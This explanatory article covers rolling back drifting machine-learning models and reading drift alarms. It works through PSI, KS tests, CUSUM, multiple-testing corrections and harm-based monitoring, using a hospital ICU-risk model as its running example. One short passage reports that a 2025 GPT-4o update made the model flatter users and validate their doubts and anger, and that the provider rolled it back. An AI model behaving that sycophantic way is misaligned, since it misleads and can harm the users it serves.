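# Rolling back a drifting AI model: when it makes things safer and when it does not

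## What drift and rollback are

A rollback replaces the version of a program or model now in service with an earlier one. Software operators have done this for decades, mostly to undo a bad release, and operators of machine-learning models do it too. The problem that prompts a model rollback is often called drift, a loose term for a change over time in the data a model receives, in the relation it predicts, or in its own measured behaviour.

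Suppose a hospital has a model that uses vital signs, laboratory results and ward notes to estimate each inpatient's probability of moving to intensive care within 24 hours. Nurses get a list of everyone above 20%. This month the list is long and mostly wrong. The engineer in charge still has last month's version and can restore it with one command. In the *Model Registry* of MLflow, an open-source tool for tracking models, every version has a number, and a name such as "champion" points to the version in production. The engineer restores the older model by pointing "champion" at version 6 instead of version 7. Whether this makes patients better off depends on what the command replaced and why the list got worse.

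### What the command replaces

A model version includes more than its weights, the numbers learned in training. The hospital's version includes the preprocessing (code that turns raw records into inputs and fills in missing values), the 20% threshold, and the serving code that runs the model and delivers the list. A language model's version also includes prompts, the standing instructions an operator places before each user's text. Changing any of these other parts can change the system's behaviour even if the weights stay the same.

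Preprocessing can matter as much as the weights. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements*, a study of deaths in intensive care, reports that its code filled in missing values one way during training and another at prediction time, without producing an error message. On one outside dataset, the mismatch changed AUROC by 0.13. AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a random patient who has the event above a random patient who does not (0.5 is random guessing, 1 is perfect).

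In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained that the model had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product around the model, not to the model's weights: a lower default for how much the model reasons before answering, a caching bug that kept discarding its earlier reasoning, and a line in the system prompt that limited the length of its answers. The company reverted the default after about five weeks and the prompt line after four days, and it fixed the bug. Restoring older weights would not have fixed any of these problems. Removing a line from a prompt is also a rollback, though a much smaller one than replacing the model.

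The command restores only what version 6 includes. If the threshold is stored in the alerting software, or the prompt in another repository, it keeps its current value, and the hospital may end up running a combination that nobody has tested. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) adds document collections to the list, because a language model that looks things up before answering can change its answers when someone edits the documents, with no code change to revert. Rollback also does not restore databases, caches and memories, which engineers call state, or change which patients the hospital is treating.

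### Four ways the data can change

Write X for the inputs as they truly are, Y for the outcome (intensive care within a day, or not), and X* for the inputs as the computer records them. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, separate four kinds of change, and Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, supply the distinction between X and X*. With the usual extra condition on label shift, the definitions are:

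| Kind of change | What changes | What stays the same |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Covariate shift | P(X), how common each kind of patient is | P(Y given X), the risk of each kind of patient |
| Label shift | P(Y), how common the outcome is | P(X given Y), what patients with each outcome look like |
| Concept drift | P(Y given X), the relation itself | nothing in particular |
| Data corruption | P(X* given X), how the inputs get recorded | the patients and their outcomes |

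Covariate shift occurs at the hospital when a nursing home opens nearby and more of the inpatients are over 85. The mix of patients has changed, but an 88-year-old with a given pulse and blood pressure runs the same risk as before. The shift is harmless if the model was already accurate for these patients, but its average error will rise if the training data included too few of them for it to learn their risk.

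Now suppose the flu season ends and the share of inpatients who go to intensive care falls from 9% to 4.5%, while those who do deteriorate look just like the ones who deteriorated in January. That is label shift. By Bayes' rule the odds fall by the same factor for every patient, here about 0.48. A patient whom the model rightly put at 20% in January is now at about 11%, and the model still prints 20%. (Strictly, then, label shift changes P(Y given X) too. "Concept drift" is most useful as a name for changes that no single factor of this kind could undo.)

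A change in treatment would cause concept drift in the strict sense. If the wards began giving high-flow oxygen themselves, low oxygen saturation would no longer send a patient to intensive care. Patients with low saturation would have the same inputs as before but a different outcome, while outcomes for other patients would not change. The relationship the model had learned between low saturation and intensive care would no longer hold.

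Data can become corrupted without any change in patients or medicine. For example, a laboratory might switch from reporting creatinine, a marker of kidney function, in milligrams per decilitre to micromoles per litre. The values would then be about 88 times higher, and a model expecting the old units would receive data suggesting that every patient had kidney failure. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* reports that such unit errors do occur, sometimes within a single dataset, and that the model then "is seeing different variables with the same name". Sadeghian and colleagues consider it an error to adapt a model to corrupted inputs, because the relation it should learn has not changed.

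Data corruption and real change can look identical in the data a model receives. Leest and colleagues give the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If recorded listening drops, people may be listening less, in which case more of them will leave. But the drop may also appear because two database tables no longer match and the software has filled the gaps with zeros. Subscribers are then no more likely to leave than before, and the tables need to be fixed.

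Some changes don't fit neatly into one kind of drift. When doctors order a test less often, more values are missing from the record, yet nothing is broken and the patients may be no different. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* reports that a change in the number of D-dimer tests (a blood test for clots) produced a detectable shift in the data from the hospitals it covers. An upgrade of the troponin test at two hospitals produced no detectable shift, though one might have expected it to cause trouble.

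### Calibration and ranking

A model is calibrated when its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, of the patients it assigns a 10% risk, about 10 in 100 go on to have the event. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients by risk. If a calibrated model's odds were doubled for every patient, the ranking and AUROC would stay the same, but nearly every probability would be wrong. Label shift causes the same kind of error. In the flu example, subtracting 0.74 from every patient's log-odds corrects all the probabilities.

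Miscalibration causes harm when decisions depend on a threshold. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk. On two million patients, their AUROCs were nearly equal, at 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. But NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the usual threshold of 20%, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while the well-calibrated QRISK2 would have selected 110.

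Calibration also tends to degrade before ranking ability, at least in the one hospital organisation that Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed for 18 to 24 months. One of its four models does the same job as the running example, and nobody altered it during the study. Its AUROC was 0.82 before deployment, 0.81 in the first six months and 0.78 after that. Over the same periods, its calibration slope, which should be 1 and falls below 1 when predictions are too extreme, went from 1.01 to 0.88 to 0.71. Anyone monitoring only the AUROC would have seen almost no change for the first six months. An imaging model in the same study showed the opposite pattern, losing more ranking ability (0.86 to 0.79) while its slope held at 0.89.

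### Which drifting models have a version worth returning to

People say "the model is drifting" about three quite different situations, and only some of them offer anything to go back to.

One case is a model whose weights stay fixed while the world changes. Kopanitsa's models are an example. Their calibration worsened mainly alongside missing and late inputs, with hardly any link to patients' age or sex, though these associations in four systems don't prove the cause. A much larger example is a score that the US Veterans Health Administration computes for over five million people to predict hospitalisation or death within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, held its formula fixed and looked at the riskiest tenth of patients each year. Between the 2016 and 2020 scores, the share of that tenth who had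 the outcome fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, and false positives rose by an estimated 18,288. The riskiest tenth still included about 48% of all the people who had the outcome. But the outcome had become rarer, falling from 3.8% to 3.0%, so a list of fixed length included more people who didn't have it. A rollback would not help here, because the version that performed well in 2016 is the version now running, and an earlier one would presumably be based on even older records.

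A model that its operator retrains regularly can also be said to drift. Earlier versions are then available, but the newest is usually the best one to use. Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, trained a model on emergency visits from 2016 and 2017 and ran it on the next six years, both without retraining and with retraining every three or six months. The frozen model's forecast of beds needed was off by an average of 7.4 a day, compared with 4.0 to 4.5 for the retrained ones. An operator who goes back a version gives up some of that gain. But retraining can also make a model worse, most clearly when the apparent drift that prompted it was really data corruption and the new version learned from the bad data. Going back then helps, provided someone has repaired the inputs. It removes only the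 error that the new version added, because changes in the world will affect the old version too.

Hosted models run on a provider's machines, and customers reach them by name over the internet. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes how providers change weights, safety policies and serving infrastructure behind an unchanged address. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) distinguishes version drift, where the name still refers to the same model but the provider delivers it differently, from product drift, where the name comes to refer to another model or to none. To test whether hosted models stay the same, Facchini had one OpenAI model judge startup pitches in September 2025 and again a year later, under the same dated name, varying only the founder's name and university. Founders from elite universities got more money both times, but the second premium was about four fifths of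 the first. No document that Facchini examined records a change to the model in between. A changelog does record Google's redirection of gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash in October 2026, but nothing in the model's responses shows it.

The provider of a hosted model usually still has the earlier version. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users and validate their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company patched the system prompt on the Sunday after the release and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

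The customer is in a weaker position. Four of the six companies in Facchini's review offer pinned names, which are meant to refer to a fixed version, but no contract guarantees a stable model, and providers retire pinned versions too. Open weights help only customers who run the model themselves. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 hosted models over four months, which found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models that someone else was serving. The customer can always restore its own part of the version, which consists of its prompts, thresholds and code.

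### The other responses, and what "safer" means

Besides going back, the hospital can do any of these:

- Wait and watch. The model keeps running while people look harder, which costs staff time.
- Recalibrate, which means adjusting the output probabilities and leaving the rest of the model alone.
- Retrain on recent data, once enough recent outcomes are known.
- Hand cases to people. The sepsis model that Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) present in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* marks unfamiliar patients "indeterminate" instead of scoring them.
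- Switch the model off. The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses reported too many of them, as *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* recounts.

If the inputs are corrupt, someone has to mend the data feed as well, whichever of these the hospital picks.

A rollback makes things safer if it leads to lower expected harm than these alternatives on the cases the system will now handle. Let h(a, X, Y) be the harm that follows when the hospital chooses response a and a patient with inputs X has outcome Y, and let H(a) be the average of h over the patients of the coming weeks. The rollback is the safer choice when H(rollback) is below H(a) for every other a. Last month's patients are not included in this average, but their data can help estimate it.

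Suppose that among the next 1,000 patients the current model would miss 12 who deteriorate and raise 150 false alarms, while last month's version would miss 15 and raise 90. If the hospital counts a missed patient as ten times as bad as a false alarm, the current model's errors total 270 and the old one's 240, so rolling back looks right. If it counts a miss as twenty times as bad, the two tie, and above twenty the current model is better. Now suppose the engineer recalibrates the current model so that it misses 13 and raises 80 false alarms. The recalibrated model is better than the old version at any weighting, because it makes fewer errors of both kinds.

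## Reading a drift alarm: detection statistics and false alarms

Nurses noticed that the hospital's list was wrong, but often a monitoring program raises the alarm instead. It computes a statistic from recent data and sends a message when the statistic crosses a threshold. This will sometimes happen by chance, so an engineer who rolls back after every alarm will replace good models for no reason. How often false alarms occur depends on which statistic the program uses, how many cases go into it, and how many times the program computes it.

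### Comparing batches of inputs

The population stability index, or PSI, comes from credit scoring, where lenders use it to check that current borrowers resemble the ones behind their model. The engineer divides a variable such as age into B bins and records the share p of reference patients in each bin (usually the training patients). If q is the share of the current batch in the same bin, then

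PSI = sum over the bins of (q − p) × ln(q / p)

No term can be negative, because q − p and the logarithm always have the same sign. Suppose the hospital uses five age bands that each held 20% of the training patients. After the nursing home opens, the shares in a new batch are 15%, 18%, 20%, 21% and 26%, from youngest to oldest. The PSI is about 0.033, and nearly all of it comes from the youngest and oldest bands.

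It is harder to say whether 0.033 is a large value. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the usual rule of thumb to Edward Lewis's 1994 book on credit scoring. Under this rule, the user does nothing if the value is below 0.10 and investigates if it is between 0.10 and 0.25. Above 0.25, the model may need rebuilding. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) gives 0.2 as the typical alarm threshold in financial services. The hospital would do nothing under either rule.

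None of the rules mentions the number of patients. If the true shares have not changed and the batch has n patients, then n × PSI roughly follows a chi-square distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom. Its average is B − 1, so the average PSI from chance alone is (B − 1)/n. With ten bins and 50 patients that is 0.18, almost at the alarm threshold before anything has happened. In the age example, a batch of 200 gives n × PSI = 6.5, and chance produces a value at least that high about 16% of the time. A batch of 2,000 with the same shares gives 65, which chance would practically never produce. The PSI is 0.033 in both cases. (If the reference is itself a small sample of N patients, 1/n becomes 1/n + 1/N, as Chen, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Reliability in Recommendation Systems*, set out.)

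Potgieter and colleagues simulated a million batches at each of several sizes, with ten equal bins and a cutoff of 0.25. When nothing had changed, the PSI reached the cutoff in 23.6% of batches of 50, 0.9% of batches of 100 and practically none of 200. They then simulated a moderate shift, one that would give a PSI of 0.1 in an unlimited sample. The PSI reached the cutoff in 54.6% of batches of 50 but only 0.03% of batches of 500. The paper counts the second figure as a failure to detect, though arguably the first is the error, since a cutoff of 0.25 is meant to let a shift of 0.1 pass. The same shift would therefore often lead to a rebuild in a small portfolio and almost never in a large one. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) describes work that supports this conclusion, finding that a sound cutoff has to fall as the batch grows and rise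 with the number of bins.

Potgieter and colleagues propose a replacement that tests whether the shift exceeds a tolerance chosen in advance. They recommend setting the tolerance in proportion to sampling error, so it shrinks as the batch grows. In their example with 50 borrowers in five categories, the warning level corresponds to about two borrowers per category, or 4 percentage points. With 10,000 borrowers in 20 categories, it corresponds to about 15 per category, or 0.15 points. I doubt that many lenders care about a shift that small. Basing the tolerance on the consequences of a shift would avoid this problem.

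The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, or KS test, needs no bins. For every age x, the program computes the share of the reference patients who are x or younger and the same share for the current batch. The statistic is the largest gap between the two:

KS = maximum over x of |F(x, batch) − F(x, reference)|

If nothing has changed, there is a 5% chance that the gap exceeds roughly 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/N), where n is the number of patients in the batch and N is the number in the reference data. A test at the 5% level uses that value as its cutoff. With 30,000 reference patients, the cutoff is 9.6 percentage points for a batch of 200 and 1.2 points for a batch of 20,000.

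Unlike the PSI rule, this cutoff adjusts to the batch size, which keeps false alarms at a known rate. It also means that in a very large batch almost any difference counts as a change. Chen and colleagues, who work at the job site Indeed, compared the scores of successive retrained models over millions of emails. The KS test rejected stability at all eight transitions, including one where the largest gap was 1.1 points. The PSI can also signal a change when the KS test does not. In another of their examples, the PSI was 0.284, above the usual limit for rebuilding, but the KS test gave a p-value of 0.173, meaning that chance would produce a gap that large 17% of the time. Small ups and downs in neighbouring bins all add to the PSI but largely cancel in the cumulative shares.

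Both statistics use only inputs (or the model's scores), so the program can compute them the same day. But they can't detect concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged, as in the high-flow oxygen example. *What Changed* (Oda, 2026) tested an input-only detector on artificial data streams with concept drift, and the detector missed every change. An input alarm also doesn't mean that the model's errors have increased, so some newer tests are designed to ignore harmless shifts.

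### Following errors case by case

The alternative is to wait for outcomes and count mistakes. Page's CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, dates from 1954 and processes one case at a time. The engineer specifies two distributions: f0 for the data in normal operation and f1 for the data after the change worth catching. Each new case x adds the logarithm of how much likelier it is under f1 than under f0, and the total can never fall below zero:

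W(0) = 0, and W(n) = max{0, W(n − 1) + ln[f1(x) / f0(x)]}

The program raises an alarm when W exceeds a threshold b.

Suppose a model normally gets 5% of its predictions wrong and the engineer wants to detect a rise to 10%. Each wrong prediction adds ln(0.10/0.05) = 0.693 to the sum and each right one subtracts ln(0.95/0.90) = 0.054, so about 13 right predictions cancel one wrong one. While the error rate is 5%, the sum loses an average of 0.017 per prediction and keeps returning to zero, but at 10% it gains an average of 0.021.

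The figure of 0.0207 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, a measure of how much evidence each case gives, on average, that the change has happened. For error rates p0 and p1 it is

D = p1 × ln(p1/p0) + (1 − p1) × ln[(1 − p1)/(1 − p0)]

(The PSI is the same kind of quantity, computed in both directions and added up.)

CUSUM can detect changes that are invisible to the eye in a plot. In *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) show a series of random readings with a standard deviation of 1, whose average moves from 0 to 0.1 after 500 readings. CUSUM with a threshold of 2 detects the change 60 readings after it occurs. A threshold of 1 would react sooner to a real change, but in this series it gives a false alarm at reading 112.

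Many monitoring tools include two other detectors, DDM and ADWIN. DDM compares the model's running error rate with its lowest rate so far and raises an alarm when the difference is too large to attribute to chance. ADWIN keeps a window of recent results and drops the older part whenever its average differs significantly from that of the newer part.

### The price of fewer false alarms

The average run length is the expected number of cases before a false alarm. The detection delay is the number of cases between a real change and the alarm. Raising the threshold lengthens both, though at very different rates.

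Wang and Xie (2022), in *Sequential change-point detection*, give the reasoning. As long as nothing has changed, the exponential of the running sum has an expected value of 1 at every step. It follows that a climb starting from zero reaches b before falling back with probability at most e^(−b). Every climb takes at least one case, so the average wait for a false alarm is at least e^b cases. After a real change the sum gains D per case and needs about b/D cases to reach the threshold. The run length therefore grows exponentially with b while the delay grows only in proportion to it, and combining the two gives

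detection delay ≈ ln(average run length) / D

Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, cite proofs that for very long run lengths no detector can do better than this.

For the rise from 5% to 10%, a run length of 10,000 gives a detection delay of 9.21/0.0207, or about 446 labelled cases. A run length of 1,000,000 gives a delay of about 669. If the hospital sees 200 new patients a day, the longer run length reduces false alarms from one every 50 days to one every 14 years and adds roughly one day of delay. The longer run length is well worth choosing if the engineer can wait the extra day.

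Small changes take much longer to detect. If the error rate rises only from 5% to 6%, D is 0.00099 and the delay at a run length of 10,000 is about 9,300 cases, or more than six weeks at 200 patients a day. For small rises, D is roughly proportional to the square of the rise, so halving the rise roughly quadruples the delay.

These delays are somewhat pessimistic. The formula is exact only in the limit of very long run lengths, and e^b is only a guaranteed minimum for the run length. With b = ln(10,000) = 9.2, the actual run length for the 5% to 10% case is about 750,000, because most climbs are much more likely to fail than the bound assumes. Halme and Koivunen mention that one can find the right threshold by simulation instead. For a run length of 10,000, that threshold would be close to 4.9, and the delay would be about 200 cases instead of 446. For the rise to 6%, it would be about 1,700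 instead of 9,300. Each hundredfold increase in run length would still add about 223 cases of delay in the 5% to 10% example, as the formula predicts.

A detector can also have a long average run length and still often give false alarms early, as Ramdas (2026) points out in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*. A detector that gives a false alarm on the first case half the time, and otherwise waits 20,000 cases, has an average run length of about 10,000, but nobody would want it. Ramdas describes a class of detectors whose chance of a false alarm within the first t cases is at most t/b, where b is now the guaranteed run length. With a guaranteed run length of 10,000, the chance of a false alarm in the first 100 cases is at most 1%. CUSUM also has this property when its f0 is right.

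In the example, the sum starts to climb once the error rate exceeds about 7.2%. If the model's normal error rate is 7.5% but the engineer entered 5%, CUSUM will raise repeated alarms when nothing is wrong. The calculation also assumes that cases are independent. A hospital that scores the same patient every day for a week may get seven errors from one unusual patient, which would raise the sum by 4.9.

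*KAISEN* shows the trade-off on clinical risk models. *KAISEN* (2026) covers models for 16 diseases, each run three times, with a shift introduced halfway through 40 consecutive windows of data. It set the CUSUM threshold at different multiples of the statistic's normal standard deviation:

| Threshold | Shifts detected | Mean delay when detected | Runs with a false alarm | Average run length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
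| 4 standard deviations | 41 of 48 | 1.5 windows | 11 of 48 | 10 windows |
| 6 standard deviations | 40 of 48 | 2.5 windows | 5 of 48 | 21 windows |
| 8 standard deviations | 38 of 48 | 2.9 windows | 3 of 48 | 52 windows |

Doubling the threshold made the run length five times as long and about doubled the delay, much as the theory would suggest. It also resulted in three fewer detections. The theory doesn't predict missed detections because it assumes the detector can run until it raises an alarm, but here the data ended 20 windows after the shift.

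Detector performance varies a lot outside the conditions of the theory. In *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark*, Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026) ran the same detectors on the errors of three learning algorithms, all on one artificial stream with gradual drift. DDM's false alarms were on average 238,456 cases apart with one algorithm, 23,130 with another and 1,408 with the third. CUSUM varied less, from 28,891 to 91,195, but it missed between 30% and 60% of the drifts. A run length measured on one model is therefore a poor guide to the next, and an engineer who changes the model should measure it again. This includes rolling back, since the older version makes different errors.

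In Oda's tests, DDM at its default settings raised alarms on 80% of the streams in which nothing changed, and no setting Oda tried eliminated its false alarms. Page–Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM, could avoid false alarms entirely, but only at a threshold where it missed every drift in one family of streams. The tests used ten runs per family, so the percentages are rough.

Any detector that counts errors also has to wait for outcomes. The hospital knows within a day who went to intensive care, but payment companies often wait 120 days or more before they evaluate a fraud model, according to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*. The label delay adds to the detection delay. When Oda held the labels back by 1,000 cases, detection came 2,300 cases after the change instead of 1,300. With a delay of 2,000 cases, it came after 3,300.

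A customer of a hosted language model may have no labelled cases, but can create some by asking questions with known answers. He, Wen and colleagues (2026) did this in *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List*, using 100 or 150 benchmark questions for each of the companies serving the same open-weight models. Suppose a service normally gets 20% of the questions wrong and the customer wants to detect a rise to 25%. D is then 0.0074, and for a run length of 10,000 questions the formula gives a delay of about 1,250 questions, or a little over eight days at 150 questions a day.

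### How repeated checks add up

A false-alarm rate of 5% applies to a single test. A monitoring program usually tests many features every day, so even a low rate can produce many false alarms. *Kolmogorov-Smirnov*, a documentation page for Seldon's drift-detection library Alibi Detect, describes the usual method, which is to run a separate KS test on each feature and then combine the results.

If a monitor tests 14 independent features daily, each at the 5% level, the chance that it raises no false alarm on a day when nothing has changed is 0.95^14, or 49%. At least one feature therefore gives a false alarm on about half of such days, or about 187 days in a year without drift. Real features are correlated (patients with a fast pulse often have low blood pressure too), so their false alarms tend to fall on the same days, and the share of days with a false alarm is lower, though still far above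 5%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With 14 features, each test uses a level of 0.05/14 = 0.0036, and the chance of any false alarm on a given day is at most 5%, even if the features are correlated.

Lowering the significance level from 5% to 0.36% makes each test less sensitive. For a batch of 200 patients and a large reference, the KS cutoff rises from a gap of 9.6 percentage points to 12.6. To catch the same gap as before, the hospital would need about 70% more patients in each batch. A test that catches a given shift 80% of the time at the 5% level catches it about 45% of the time at 0.36%, assuming the statistic is roughly normally distributed. The loss is worst when only one feature has changed, such as creatinine after a laboratory switches units in part of its reports, because testing the 13 other features makes the threshold stricter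 without adding any evidence.

Seldon's library also offers a correction based on the false discovery rate, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the features it flags. It detects more changes than Bonferroni when several features change together. When nothing has changed, it doesn't make a false alarm less likely than Bonferroni does, because any flagged feature is a false alarm.

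Neither correction accounts for repeated testing over time. A 5% chance of a false alarm each day still means about 18 days with false alarms a year. Repeatedly testing the same growing dataset is worse, because each test is another chance to be wrong. Oda demonstrated this on streams where the drift was right at the borderline. Repeated tests gave a firm verdict in 63% of runs, split about evenly between two opposite recommendations. A method designed for continuous checking gave no verdict in such cases, but took about twice as long to reach one when the change was clear.

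A CUSUM's run length already accounts for repeated testing over time because it counts every case, but running several CUSUMs at once still makes false alarms more frequent. If the hospital ran one on each of 14 separate error streams, each with a run length of 10,000, the first false alarm would come after about 700 cases per stream. Adding ln(14) = 2.6 to each threshold restores the original run length. In the 5% to 10% example, this delays detection by 128 more cases, which seems modest compared with the effect of a Bonferroni correction on a daily test with a fixed batch.

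### Thirty days without drift

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured how often common detectors raise alarms when there is no drift. The study used Adult Income, a standard census dataset with 14 features and, after cleaning, about 30,000 people. Each simulated day, the program drew a random batch from the same data that served as the reference, so any alarm was false. Singh ran the 30-day simulation with five random seeds for each batch size from 50 to 500. The PSI used ten bins and an alarm threshold of 0.2.

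With batches of 50, the PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days. With batches of 200, it raised an alarm on an average of 1.6 days, and with batches of 300 or more, it raised none. Singh concludes that the PSI is suitable only for batches larger than about 200.

The chi-square approximation gives a way to check how general that number is. The third column of this table gives the number of false-alarm days it predicts if the 14 features are independent, each has ten equal bins, and an alarm on any feature counts:

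| Batch size | Average PSI from chance | Predicted alarm days out of 30 | Alarm days Singh reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.18 | 29.9 | 30.0 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 6.7 | 29.0 |
| 150 | 0.06 | 0.2 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 0.045 | less than 0.01 | 1.6 |

The prediction is right at 50 and far too low after that. Part of the gap comes from the approximation. In the simulations of Potgieter and colleagues, with batches of 100 and a cutoff of 0.25, false alarms were nearly three times as common as the chi-square formula predicts (0.86% against 0.30%). But even three times the predicted rate would not produce alarms on 29 days out of 30. Overlap between features can't explain the gap either, since it would reduce the number of days with alarms. The most likely reason is the distribution of the data. Several census columns have one very common value and many rare ones, so they don't divide into ten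 equal bins. A rare category that is missing from a batch of 100, or appears twice, can add a lot to the PSI.

If so, the figure of 200 is specific to this dataset. A hospital with smoother features might do well with 120 patients, while one that tracks 40 rare diagnoses might need several hundred. The engineer can find out in an afternoon by using Singh's method of drawing random batches from the reference data, computing the PSI for each, and setting the threshold at a level that those values rarely exceed.

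The results for the KS test are harder to use because the paper's text and tables disagree. According to the text, Bonferroni correction led to a "substantial reduction in false alarms" for the KS test and two other detectors, but the tables show identical counts with and without it for all three, at every batch size. The KS test's count starts at 0.4 days out of 30 and never goes higher. The paper also gives the corrected significance level for 14 features as about 0.007, which is the value for seven features. The correct value is 0.0036.

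The uncorrected row also seems to show too few false alarms. Fourteen independent tests at 5% should give false alarms on about 15 days out of 30, and even a single test should give them on about 1.5. Overlapping features and repeated values (the KS test is less likely to raise an alarm when many people share the same value) would lower the 15, but probably not to 0.4. Singh lists Alibi Detect among the software used, and Seldon's published source code for that library applies a Bonferroni correction to the KS test by default. If Singh left that setting unchanged, the "standard" results were already corrected. This is a guess, but it would explain most of the discrepancy.

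Singh recommends the KS test as a reliable default, partly because it gave so few false alarms while still detecting real shifts. When the ages in the data rose gradually by 20 years, the KS test raised an alarm on 90% of the days in the drift period and the PSI on 84%. With a rise of 5 years, the figures were 30% and 40%. If the KS test was corrected and the PSI was not, the paper compares a tuned detector with an untuned one. The detection results come only from the uncorrected settings, so they also can't show how much the correction reduces detection. The PSI counts don't depend on the correction, so they are still good evidence that a fixed threshold fails with small batches.

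### What an alarm is worth

Suppose the hospital's daily alarm goes off on 90% of days with a fault and 5% of days without one, and faults occur on 1% of days. Over 1,000 days, there are on average 10 days with a fault, and the alarm catches 9 of them. It also goes off on an average of 49.5 of the 990 days without a fault. So 9 of the 58.5 alarms are real, or about 15%.

Without other evidence, when the alarm goes off it is about five times more likely that nothing is wrong than that something is. Rolling back based on the alarm alone would therefore usually replace a model that works. Engineers who keep getting such alarms also tend to start ignoring them, so the 90% detection rate overstates how often they will act on a real problem.

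The share of alarms that are real, 15% here, depends strongly on the false-alarm rate. If that rate is 1% instead of 5%, nearly half of the alarms are real (9 out of 18.9). If 14 uncorrected tests produce false alarms on half of all days, fewer than 2% are real. Better detection helps much less, since even a detector that caught every real drift would raise the share only to 17% if the false-alarm rate stayed at 5%.

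Published benchmarks suggest that 15% is not unusually low. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) includes a comparison across four kinds of artificial drift. The average share of alarms that were real was 16% to 31% for ADWIN, 1% to 22% for CUSUM and 2% to 19% for DDM. These shares depend on how often the benchmark introduces drift, so they don't transfer directly to a hospital.

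Waiting for another day's data is often the easiest way to learn more. If the fault persists and false alarms on different days are independent, a second alarm in a row raises the probability of a real fault from 15% to about 77%. Independence is doubtful when the same problem affects both days, such as an unrepresentative reference sample, and waiting exposes another day's patients to any real fault. Iovine and colleagues treat further alarms within a set period after a detection as repeats, and an engineer who sees five alarms in a week should likewise check whether they come from five faults or one.

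The timing of an alarm can matter even more. The 1% was an average over all days, and faults are probably much more common just after a change. If one release in five brings a fault, the same alarm on the morning after a release has an 82% chance of being real. The newest version is then an obvious possible cause, though the alarm would look the same if it had been set off by the end of flu season that week.

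## Monitoring for harm instead of change

Tests such as PSI and KS react to any large enough change in the inputs, including a shift towards cases the model handles well, so a correct alarm is not always a reason to act.

### Shifts that do no harm

*Efficiently Mitigating the Impact of Data Drift on Machine Learning Pipelines* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. In the paper's simplified version of the data, many people have a bachelor's degree and a private employer, and few have a doctorate. The operator then uses the model in cities with other industries. If the share of people with a bachelor's degree and a private employer grows, accuracy hardly changes, because the model learned from many such people. If the share of people with doctorates grows, accuracy may fall. A test for changes in the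 inputs can give an equally strong alarm in both cases.

The hospital model's average error is also each group's error weighted by its share of patients. Suppose the model is wrong for 4% of patients under 85 and 12% of older patients. If the older group grows from 10% to 25% of patients, the average error rises from 4.8% to 6%. If instead patients in their forties replace patients in their sixties, and the model is equally accurate for both, the average error stays at 4.8% however large the PSI gets.

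To find the weak groups, Dong and colleagues mark each prediction on labelled data as right or wrong and train a decision tree to separate the two. Each branch of the tree describes a group. The researchers treat drift as harmful when groups with below-average accuracy make up a larger share of the new data. The method is meant for covariate shift and does not protect against changes in the relation between inputs and outcome.

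### Testing whether the error has risen

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, leave the inputs aside and test the error itself. They need true outcomes and a measure of error with a fixed upper limit, such as the share of wrong predictions. For a 5% chance of a false alarm, the test goes like this:

1. The engineer takes labelled cases from a period when the model worked well and computes an upper bound U on its error in that period. The true error exceeds U with probability at most 2.5%.
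2. The engineer chooses a tolerance ε, the largest rise in error that is acceptable.
3. After each new labelled case, the program computes a lower bound L(t) on the current error. The chance that L(t) is ever above the true value is at most 2.5%.
4. The program raises an alarm when L(t) > U + ε.

If the error has not risen by more than ε, an alarm can occur only when one of the two bounds is wrong. The chance of that is at most 5%, however long the program runs.

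The lower bounds in step 3 come from a confidence sequence. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value only at a single sample size chosen in advance. A confidence sequence has an interval for every sample size, and with 95% probability all of them contain the true value. For normally distributed readings with a standard deviation of 1, Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, give the interval

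average ± 1.7 × √{[ln ln(2t) + 0.72 × ln(10.4/α)] / t}

where t is the number of readings and α the permitted chance of error. At α = 5% and 1,000 readings, this is about 2.1 times as wide as the ordinary interval. For predictions that are simply right or wrong, half the width is enough.

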